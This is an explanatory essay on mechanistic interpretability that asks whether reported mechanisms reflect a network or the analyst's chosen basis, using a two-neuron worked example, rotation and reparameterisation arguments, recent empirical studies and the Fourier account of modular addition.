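# Whether a mechanistic explanation reflects the model or the analyst's choice of basis

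## What is a basis, and how can it shape an explanation?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, but no labels showing which of them belong together or what they stand for. A researcher therefore has to choose a vocabulary, meaning the set of terms in which to explain the network. These terms might be single units of the network, waves, directions that a second network has learned, or curves.

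The same network can look simple when described in one basis and complicated in another. Any mechanism a researcher reports may therefore reflect the choice of basis rather than how the network works.

### Activations, neurons and layers

A neural network turns its input (a sentence, an image, a pair of numbers to add) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a table of weights set during training, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The layer's outputs for a given input are called activations, and a list of them is a vector. A vector of two activations is a point on a plane, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. A vector of a thousand activations is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions.

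Each position in a list of activations is called a neuron. Some researchers use the word only for positions directly after a nonlinear function, while *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any position in any list of activations.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running total called the residual stream. The model converts each word or piece of a word into a vector, and each layer then takes the total so far as input and adds its own output to it. These outputs come from attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that rotating the residual stream, along with every weight matrix connected to it,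 would not change the model's behavior. Inside an MLP, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This singles out the neuron axes, which researchers call a privileged basis.

### Two vectors in two bases

A basis is a set of directions such that every vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The computer stores a layer's activations in the neuron basis, which has one axis per neuron. For example, in a layer with two neurons, an input P might produce the activations (1, 1) and an input Q might produce (1, −1). Both activation vectors have two nonzero coordinates in this basis.

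We can also describe the inputs using two directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2. Dividing by √2 gives u and v a length of 1. We find an input's coordinate along each direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For P, this gives (1 + 1)/√2 = √2 along u and (1 − 1)/√2 = 0 along v, so P becomes (√2, 0). The same calculation turns Q into (0, √2). Each input now has one nonzero coordinate instead of two, but the lengths of P and Q, the angle between them, and the network are unchanged. Researchers call a description with few nonzero coordinates sparse.

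To learn what a component does, researchers often ablate it, meaning they replace its value with an uninformative one, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and see what changes. Here is the result of setting the first coordinate to zero in each basis.

| State of the layer, in neuron coordinates | Input P | Input Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| After zeroing neuron 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
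| After zeroing the coordinate along u | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Zeroing neuron 1 alters both inputs, P and Q, while zeroing the coordinate along u removes P and leaves Q unchanged. Both calculations are correct, but an analyst who saw only the first result would report a component that the two inputs share, and one who saw only the second would report a component dedicated to P.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Neuron 1 equals 1 on both inputs, so replacing it with its average instead of zero changes nothing, and this shared component appears unused. The coordinate along u averages √2/2, and substituting that average moves P to (½, ½) and Q to (1½, −½), so a component dedicated to one input appears to be shared by both.

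### Features and four vocabularies

A feature is a property of the input that an analyst takes the network to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. In the example, "the input is P" could be a feature and u its direction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the property and sometimes for the part of the network that represents it. Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle. Distinguishing them helps because two analysts can agree that a model represents refusal, for example, but disagree about where and in what form. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests without being the only form in which the model represents refusal, or a complete one.

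Neurons are the obvious units to start with because the network is already divided into them, but a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this effect in small networks, but Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for large language models.

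A Fourier basis describes a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which suits anything that repeats, like the hours on a clock. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers on such a cycle using a Fourier strategy, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The pair u and v is the smallest Fourier basis, where u is a constant wave and v flips its sign at every step.

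Learned dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few entries in a long list of directions. Each activation vector x becomes a weighted sum of dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant vector b and whatever error remains:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + error, with most of the weights f equal to zero.

The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions. Such a dictionary is not strictly a basis, because the same vector can be written in more than one way. For example, if a dictionary contains the two neuron axes and the unit vector u = (1, 1)/√2, then (1, 1) is either one step along each axis or √2 steps along u.

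The remaining vocabulary consists of shapes called manifolds. Here, a manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which some quantity varies. For example, the months of the year might lie around a circle, with March between February and April. A list of separate directions can include all twelve months without showing how they are arranged. Sharkey and colleagues report this as one criticism of learned dictionaries.

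### Circuits and their scores

A mechanistic explanation describes how a model's parts produce a behaviour, which a list of features alone does not do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka follow the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, what the parts do, and how they are organized. Williams and colleagues stress that such an explanation should show how one could change the behaviour by changing the parts. For neural networks, the explanation is usually a circuit, a subset of components and connections that the analyst claims carries out one behaviour. The field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), so support for an explanation depends largely on experiments.

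These experiments include ablation and patching. In patching, the researcher replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a different input. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the researcher runs a model on "The teacher", inserts one neuron's value from a run on "The teachers", and measures how far the model's preference shifts between "is" and "are". In the two-neuron layer, patching neuron 2 from Q into a run on P turns (1, 1) into (1, −1), the state that Q produces. Patching the coordinate along u instead gives (0, 0), a state that neither input produces.

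To score a circuit, the example needs an output. Call the two neurons' activations h₁ and h₂, and let the next layer compute h₁ + h₂ as the score for the answer "P" and h₁ − h₂ as the score for "Q". Measure performance as the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, averaged over the two inputs. The intact network gets 2. Now ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and ask how much of that performance survives:

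faithfulness = (circuit score − all-ablated score) / (full-model score − all-ablated score)

The all-ablated score is what the network gets when the researcher ablates every component, so it serves as the zero of the scale. Completeness has the same form, but the researcher ablates the circuit itself and keeps the rest:

completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − all-ablated score) / (full-model score − all-ablated score)

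Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Despite the name, low completeness is good, because it means nothing outside the circuit can perform the task.

If we replace every value with its average, as Arora and colleagues do, the layer's state is (1, 0) on both inputs and its performance is 0. Neuron 2 alone then has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, which makes it a perfect circuit of one component. The direction u alone scores ½ on both measures, and an analyst who works with u and v needs both directions for a perfect circuit. Sparser activations therefore do not guarantee a smaller circuit, since the basis of u and v gave the sparser activations but gives the larger circuit.

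These numbers also depend on what the researcher measures. If the researcher scores the right answer's own value instead of the margin, and ablates to zero instead of to the average, both of neuron 2's scores drop to ½. Published definitions differ at least as much. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), completeness is the fraction of the target word's probability that remains after the circuit is removed, and faithfulness can exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit on balance suppress the answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), faithfulness is a divergence between the output probabilities of the model and those of the circuit. The best possible value is then 0, so a faithfulness of 0.1 could be excellent or dismal depending on the definition. All these scores measure only the network's final performance, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025)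 cautions that a good score does not guarantee a match with the internal computation.

### Where the choice enters

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what its parts do, and validating the description. The analyst's choice of vocabulary affects all three steps.

The choice of basis limits what the analyst looks for. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even methods that start without a list of concepts assume some unit of analysis. In the two-neuron layer, a search for a neuron that is active on only one input fails, because neuron 1 has the same value on both inputs and neuron 2 differs only in sign. A search over all directions finds u and v. An analyst who ran only the first search might conclude that the layer has no dedicated representation of P.

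The wording of a finding also depends on the coordinates used. The layer contains a detector for P and a detector for Q when described in terms of u and v, but a constant and a sign when described in terms of neurons. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, gives a larger example using Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into a working transformer, so the algorithm is known from the start. The program checks whether the current letter is a B that directly follows an A. Erramilli ran it on all 243 possible inputs and described it in two sets of coordinates. The compiler's full set includes a finished "AB" detector, so a weighted sum of coordinates accounts for the result perfectly and the program looks additive. The restricted set has coordinates only for the previous letter and the current one. A weighted sum of these explains about half of the variance, and the program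 looks like an interaction because a perfect fit needs the product of "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B".

The choice of basis also affects which components the analyst tests. Someone who works with u and v will ablate u and v, find that each accounts for half of the performance, and have no reason to test neuron 2, which would show that one component is enough. For this reason, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want researchers to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and check it against neighbouring levels. For example, a researcher who finds a selective neuron would check whether the computation survives in the wider population of neurons. Erramilli likewise calls the choice of coordinates "an experimental hypothesis".

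### Translations and rivals

Some differences in vocabulary are harmless. If p and q are the coordinates along u and v, then h₂ = (p − q)/√2, so "the answer depends on neuron 2" and "the answer depends on p minus q" make the same claim. Experiments can also be described in either basis. Setting p to zero is the same edit as replacing h₁ with (h₁ − h₂)/2 and h₂ with (h₂ − h₁)/2. This edit looks odd in terms of neurons, but an analyst who made it would see P disappear and Q remain, as in the table. The two ablations seemed to conflict only because they were different experiments that were both called "ablate the first coordinate".

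Two descriptions are rivals when they predict different results for the same intervention. Another analyst might propose that the next layer outputs "P" when p is above 1 and "Q" when q is above 1. This threshold account is right on every unaltered input, because the relevant coordinate is √2, about 1.41. Setting neuron 1 to zero during a run on P changes the state to (0, 1), which makes p about 0.71 and q about −0.71. The threshold account then predicts no answer, while the account based on neuron 2 predicts "P" by the same margin as before. A single run with this change shows that the threshold account is wrong for this network.

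In Erramilli's compiled program, a weighted sum over the full coordinates and a product over the restricted ones are translations of each other, because the finished detector is that product. A weighted sum over the restricted coordinates is a rival to both. Erramilli tested this rival by removing the detector from the final residual stream and writing back a reconstruction. The additive reconstruction restored about 55% of the variance in the output, while the product restored all of it.

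Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This view is surely right for translations, which differ only in convenience. It is less reassuring for rivals, where at most one account can predict the result correctly. An experiment may not show which one, because, as Hu and colleagues stress, the effect of a single intervention is often compatible with several accounts of what a component does. The researcher therefore has to find an intervention for which the accounts predict different effects.

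Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, turn the idea of a translation into a formal criterion. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test case was deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can sort the list and compare it with the right order, or it can count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva wrote six such procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy barely distinguished the procedures. Sun and Toneva therefore compared the networks' internal activations by measuring how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's, so a change of basis alone does not count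 as a difference. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones. The analyst's choice still plays a part, because Sun and Toneva had to tie each interpretation to a chosen level of computational detail. Without one, their definition of equivalence gave pathological results.

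## Does a network have coordinates of its own?

Sun and Toneva's comparison treats a network and its rotated copy as the same. This is reasonable for many parts of a network, because the rotation can be a function-preserving reparameterisation, a change to the weights that leaves every output as it was. In other parts, particular axes are distinct from the rest, and training seems to make some axes slightly distinct even where the architecture barely distinguishes between them. The choice of basis would rest entirely with the analyst only if all bases were interchangeable, with nothing to distinguish a network's neurons from any other set of axes.

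### Changes that leave every output the same

In the two-neuron example, the scores for "P" and "Q" were h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. We can write them together as Wh, where W is the matrix of readout weights. Now rotate every activation vector by 45 degrees with a matrix R. The transpose Rᵀ rotates vectors back, so building it into the readout cancels the rotation:

Wh = (WRᵀ)(Rh)

The rotation moves P from (1, 1) to (0, √2) and Q from (1, −1) to (√2, 0). The new readout multiplies the second coordinate by √2 to score "P" and the first by √2 to score "Q". P still scores 2 and 0, and Q still scores 0 and 2.

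A linear readout allows activations to be stretched as well as rotated. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows that multiplying them by any invertible matrix D leaves the scores unchanged, provided the readout changes from W to WD⁻¹. For example, we can double neuron 1 and halve the weights that read it. P becomes (2, 1) and Q becomes (2, −1), and the scores stay the same. But the cosine similarity of P and Q, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way, rises from 0 to 0.6.

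Attention heads have a similar freedom. A head computes a query vector for the word that receives information and a key vector for each word that might supply it. If A is the matrix that produces queries and B the matrix that produces keys, the attention score between words x and y is (Ax)ᵀ(By), or xᵀ(AᵀB)y. The scores therefore depend on A and B only through the product AᵀB, so we can multiply the keys by any invertible matrix M and the queries by the transpose of its inverse without changing any score.

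Many current models restrict this freedom with rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the word's position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that one may then only rotate and rescale within each pair. The encoding therefore picks out a set of planes inside the head, but no particular axes within a plane.

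### Where the architecture fixes the axes

A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, gives different results depending on whether a rotation comes before or after it. Applied to h = (1, −1), it gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating h first gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. For the opposite vector, (−1, 1), the ReLU alone would keep the second coordinate. Rotating first gives about (−1.41, 0), which the ReLU sets to zero, and no later weights can restore the vector. Later weights can undo the effect of swapping two neurons or multiplying one by a positive number. Those are the only linear changes of basis for which this is true in a ReLU layer, which is why the hidden activations of an MLP have a privileged basis.

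A privileged basis makes activations more likely to line up with certain axes but does not guarantee it. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested for this alignment in small autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. Bird replaced the usual activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, with one that acts along other directions, in one case 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. Bird then swept a cone through the planes spanned by these directions and counted the activations inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the directions in which the function acted, and the neuron axes had no special status. Bird also avoided normalisation and optimisers that could favour an axis, so the function probably caused the clustering. This suggests that, at least in networks this small, neuron axes matter because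 the usual function acts along them.

No such function acts on the residual stream, so the rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues applies there, with two qualifications.

Which rotations of the stream preserve the model's function depends partly on normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, which no rotation changes. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one, which removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1). Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, therefore allows any rotation for models with RMSNorm, but only rotations that leave this direction in place for models with LayerNorm. Normalisation usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which we can fold into the next weight matrix before rotating.

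The other qualification concerns Adam, the algorithm most language model developers use to update weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update separately, according to that weight's recent gradients. A rotated copy of a network would compute the same outputs, but Adam would train it along a different path. Training could therefore favour the stored coordinates even though the finished network would work equally well in others.

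### A rotation test of twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether this happens. They took 12 models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream while the models processed sentences and words. Three of the models were Mamba models, which do not use attention.

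The test compares a model's axes with a target, such as the units of another model. For each target unit, de Varda and colleagues found the axis that correlated with it most strongly, then measured that pair's correlation on held-out data. They repeated this after random rotations, which preserve all distances between activation vectors, and after a rotation trained to maximize the correlation. The native axes, in which the computer stores the activations, would score the same as randomly rotated ones if they were arbitrary, and as high as the trained rotation if they were ideal for the target.

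The first target was other language models. De Varda and colleagues paired Pythia-160M with each of the others and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. On 627 sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The two Pythias had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by a similar amount.

The second target was the brain activity of nine people who had read the same sentences in a scanner, in two experiments. These correlations were much lower, and random rotation reduced them from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The third target was a set of linguistic features, including whether a sentence is grammatical and how people rate a word's pleasantness.

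| Target | Native minus random | Native axes scored higher in |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
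| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The gaps are small. In the comparison between models, a random axis achieves more than 90% of the native score, so most of the match doesn't depend on the native coordinates. But the gaps nearly always have the same sign, which would be very unlikely if the coordinates were arbitrary.

The trained rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, and by a wide margin for some models and linguistic features. One rotation trained on all 16 feature tasks together did about as well as a separate rotation for each. This does not establish that the model computes along the shared rotation's axes, because de Varda and colleagues fitted the rotation to features they had already chosen. Those tasks involve only 23 quantities, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has room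 for a separate axis for each. The result shows how well single axes can do when an analyst already knows what to look for.

When de Varda and colleagues trained linear readouts for the linguistic features, the weights concentrated on fewer units in the native basis than in random rotations, in every model. They also compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, at five sizes and 29 points in training. At the start, the gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It had grown to 0.014 by the end, so the preference for native axes comes mostly from training. The largest increase came after about a fifth of the training steps.

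De Varda and colleagues name Adam as a possible cause. They suggest that a residual-stream coordinate that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons may inherit what those neurons respond to, but they have not tested this. They call the axes "partially canonical". A privileged axis can still respond to several unrelated things, because it only has to do better than a random direction to pass the test. The result also concerns the residual stream, whereas Arora and colleagues traced circuits through MLP neurons, which the nonlinearity privileges anyway.

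### Same outputs, different measurements

A slight preference for the native axes still leaves much freedom in the choice of coordinates, and this freedom can distort common measurements. Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, applied an invertible transformation to its hidden activations, and adjusted the readout so that all predictions stayed the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and so did one or two of every ten nearest neighbours. In a small image classifier, the similarities changed less, by 0.05, but about as many neighbours changed. A researcher who infers from cosine similarity that a network treats two inputs as alike may partly be measuring the scaling of the network's coordinates.

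Rotations preserve angles, so they cannot cause this problem, but they can change an estimate of how many dimensions the activations use. Karasan studied parallel analysis, which shuffles each coordinate's values separately across the data and counts the components that have more variance in the real data than in the shuffled data. The shuffled data depend on the choice of coordinates, so a rotation can change the count.

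For example, suppose a data set for the two-neuron layer contains many copies of P and Q in equal numbers. In neuron coordinates, neuron 1 never varies and neuron 2 has a variance of 1. Shuffling leaves the largest component's variance at 1, so the method counts no components. Along u and v, each coordinate has a variance of ½, and whenever one is high the other is low. Shuffling breaks this link and reduces the largest component's variance to about ½. The largest component of the real data still has a variance of 1, so the method now counts one component.

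Karasan found the same effect in five language models. In a control where the real variances stayed the same, changing the coordinates altered the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The count was also used in a score for deciding whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Changing the coordinates reversed a median of 26% of these decisions, while repeating the analysis with new random shuffles reversed none.

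Gradients have the same weakness. Researchers often treat a large gradient as a sign that a component matters, and use gradients to choose which attention heads to remove. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied a head's query weights by a number c and divided its key weights by c. The attention scores stayed the same, but the query gradients shrank by a factor of c and the key gradients grew by the same factor. Choosing a suitable c for each head can therefore produce any gradient ranking of the heads without changing the model's outputs. In one sentiment classifier, the rankings before and after rescaling disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After the heads were removed, one model was 94.84% accurate and the other was 50.92% accurate, which is about chance.

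Some measurements do not depend on the choice of basis but can still reveal something about what a component does. Bento computed how much a head's query-key product changes with the distance between words, relative to its size when position plays no part. Permitted changes of basis do not affect this ratio, which requires only the weights. It was consistently low in induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the ratio and scores on a test of induction behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74.

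### Frames that depend on the seed

Two networks may also settle into different coordinates without anyone transforming them. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer language models that differed only in their random seed. Oskin aligned two of them by their readouts, which matched fairly well (R² = 0.81, where 1 would be perfect), and compared the directions that carried concepts in the layers before the readout. The two sets of directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random sets and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements of a single model.

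This may not conflict with the finding that two Pythias share a slight preference for the same axes, because a correlation gap of 0.02, spread over hundreds of axes, could easily be too small to show up in an overall angle between frames. Together, the two results suggest that the seed determines most of the orientation, with a weak bias towards the stored axes.

If the frame makes no difference to the model, a researcher should be able to choose it. Oskin chose a random set of perpendicular axes before training and penalized correlations between activations along different axes in the first six layers. These models also had a fixed rotation halfway through the network, which made training more reliable. Seven of eight runs succeeded, compared with five of nine for ordinary training. In the successful runs, the remaining correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker along the chosen axes than in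 comparison frames.

Performance was slightly worse. Compared with successful ordinary runs, accuracy fell from 0.266 to 0.265 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage and from 0.805 to 0.796 on a grammar test. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5.

### Is a coordinate-dependent finding about the model?

"The model" can mean either the function that turns inputs into outputs or the particular weights that compute it. Karasan requires claims about the function to be invariant under reparameterisations that preserve it. This is surely right, because if two sets of weights compute the same function, a number that differs between them cannot describe that function. Such a number may still describe the weights, however. So when Oskin concludes that much of what interpretability researchers try to recover was "determined by the seed", it does not follow that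 what they recover is not about the model.

A mechanistic explanation, however, is a claim about how particular weights produce the outputs, so it would be useless if it did not distinguish Sun and Toneva's sorting networks from their counting networks. No change of basis turns sorting into counting, so this example does not show that coordinates themselves matter. Kim's rescaled attention heads come closer to showing this. Plain gradient descent changes the query-key product by a sum of two terms, and rescaling by c multiplies one by c² and the other by 1/c². Two models with identical outputs can therefore behave differently after one more training step. The size of c does not affect the present function, but it is a fact about the weights and affects what the model will learn next.

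Rotating a model's activations preserves all their distances and angles, so a method that uses only these quantities would give the same result before and after. It would miss that the native axes match other models and brain responses better than the rotated axes do. This better match is evidence about what training tends to produce, even though the model's outputs do not depend on it.

The inference fails as a general rule, but it does limit what a finding can support. In Oskin's models, the chosen frame became a real property of the trained weights, and one could test it by measuring correlations. But the task did not require this frame, and we should not expect another model to share it. Similarly, a researcher who finds a feature along some axis of one network cannot claim that the task requires that axis, or that other networks share it, until the finding recurs in networks with other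 seeds.

### Deriving a basis from the computation

One could derive the basis from the network's own computation instead of choosing between neurons and arbitrary rotations. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *The Local Interaction Basis*. Their method works backwards from the last layer. In each layer, it starts with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It discards directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then uses derivatives averaged over the data to calculate how strongly each direction affects the next layer. Finally, it rotates the basis so that its axes follow the strongest effects, and drops directions that affect nothing downstream.

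In five small transformers that performed modular addition, the new basis contained 3 irrelevant directions in the middle layer, compared with about 14 in the principal component basis. But its directions were no easier to interpret, and the connections between them were sparser in only some layers. The method worked better on small image classifiers, where it found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this direction to the value typical of the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

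In the language model GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others made little sense. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Superposition would break that assumption, but the experiments do not show that it is why those directions made little sense.

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors that add up to it. The method aims for simple components, with the network needing as few as possible for any one input. Each component is as large as the network itself, so the method takes a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, uses smaller components and tests which ones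 the network needs for a given input by randomly weakening the others. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that overlapped or spanned several neurons, but neither had decomposed a full language model.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did so with a revised method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read the activations along one direction and write along another. There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method can handle superposition. A second network learns to predict which pieces are needed for each input. Removing the other pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output much. The main change is that the method also searches for the most damaging combinations, whereas earlier methods tested only random ones.

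The two-neuron layer shows how such requirements can select a basis. We can split the readout W into pieces that read neurons 1 and 2, or into pieces that read along u and v. If the exact scores matter, the split along u and v is simpler, because each input needs only one of its pieces but both of the neuron pieces. However, language models convert scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. The piece that reads neuron 1 adds the same amount to both scores, so we can always remove it, and both splits then need one piece per input.

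Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that would break this tie. The penalty on a piece grows with the number of inputs that need it, so it favours u and v, which each serve one input, over neuron 2, which serves both. Both splits fit the outputs, so the basis here comes from the researchers' definition of simplicity. They acknowledge that other definitions are possible and that theirs may not be the best.

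They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role, such as one in the second attention layer that responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Most of the pieces they examined in the query and key matrices spread over all the attention heads in the layer. One query piece and one key piece together directed attention to recent words in several heads at once, and removing their interaction destroyed this attention. An analyst who treated each head as a unit would have found one that mainly attends to the previous word, and could have missed that it shares the mechanism with other heads.

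The number of pieces also seems to depend more on the network than on the analyst. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in regular use. By contrast, the number of active features in the learned dictionaries they tested grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that the number of pieces in use is not an artefact of how many the analyst makes available, although its stability could still reflect a consistent bias in the method.

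The decomposition is approximate. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces finds ones that change the outputs moderately, but a search 16 times as long finds ones that change them drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how information flows between pieces but did not fully explain how the pieces combine inside the MLP nonlinearities, where the neuron axes are privileged.

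## Does a Fourier explanation of modular arithmetic describe the network or the task?

To add two numbers modulo p, we add them as usual, divide by p and keep the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Small networks can learn this task, and researchers explain the networks' solution as a calculation with Fourier waves. But these waves suit anything that repeats, and one can write any list of numbers as a sum of them. The waves might therefore come from the task or from the analyst's mathematics, and tell us little about the network.

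### Adding with angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. Each input number is a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the number's position and zeros everywhere else. The output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data before it could answer the rest, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking.

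According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network first turns each number into angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the network stores this angle as a cosine and a sine. It then adds the angles for a and b with two trigonometric identities. If x is the angle for a and y is the angle for b, their sum x + y is w_k(a + b), and the identities are:

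cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Finally, it compares the result with the angle for each possible answer c and adds up the matches over several frequencies, each with a weight α_k:

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 9 and 5 become 270° and 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2. The answer 2 scores 1, and the answer 3, which is 30° away, scores about 0.87.

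A single frequency leaves near-ties between the correct answer and some wrong ones. With frequency k = 14 and modulus p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the scores from both frequencies eliminates it, and a few more frequencies eliminate the other near-ties.

### The evidence from the trained network

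Nanda and colleagues began with the embedding, the table of weights that turns each number into a vector. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength there. Later parts of the network used five of these, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The matrix that turns MLP activations into scores could have up to 113 independent directions, but nearly all of it lies in ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along these ten directions, cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the MLP activations. The sum of five cosines in the scoring formula explains 95% of the variance in the final scores.

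Individual neurons also fit this description. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a single-frequency formula explains more than 85% of the variance. The frequencies therefore stay mostly separate in the neuron basis, which the nonlinearity privileges. The sparse embedding does not guarantee this, because a rotation of the MLP activations would mix the frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the network. For comparison, guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

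| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all other frequencies from the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the final scores also increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the table are tiny in absolute terms, so the last two rows matter most. They show that the network is nearly perfect with only ten directions and does worse than guessing without them.

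Removing a frequency from the scores shows what the output consists of but not how the network produced it, because the removal happens after the network has finished computing. The changes to neurons and MLP directions intervene inside the network, but even these leave some room for other mechanisms, such as the "pizza" algorithm, which combines waves differently.

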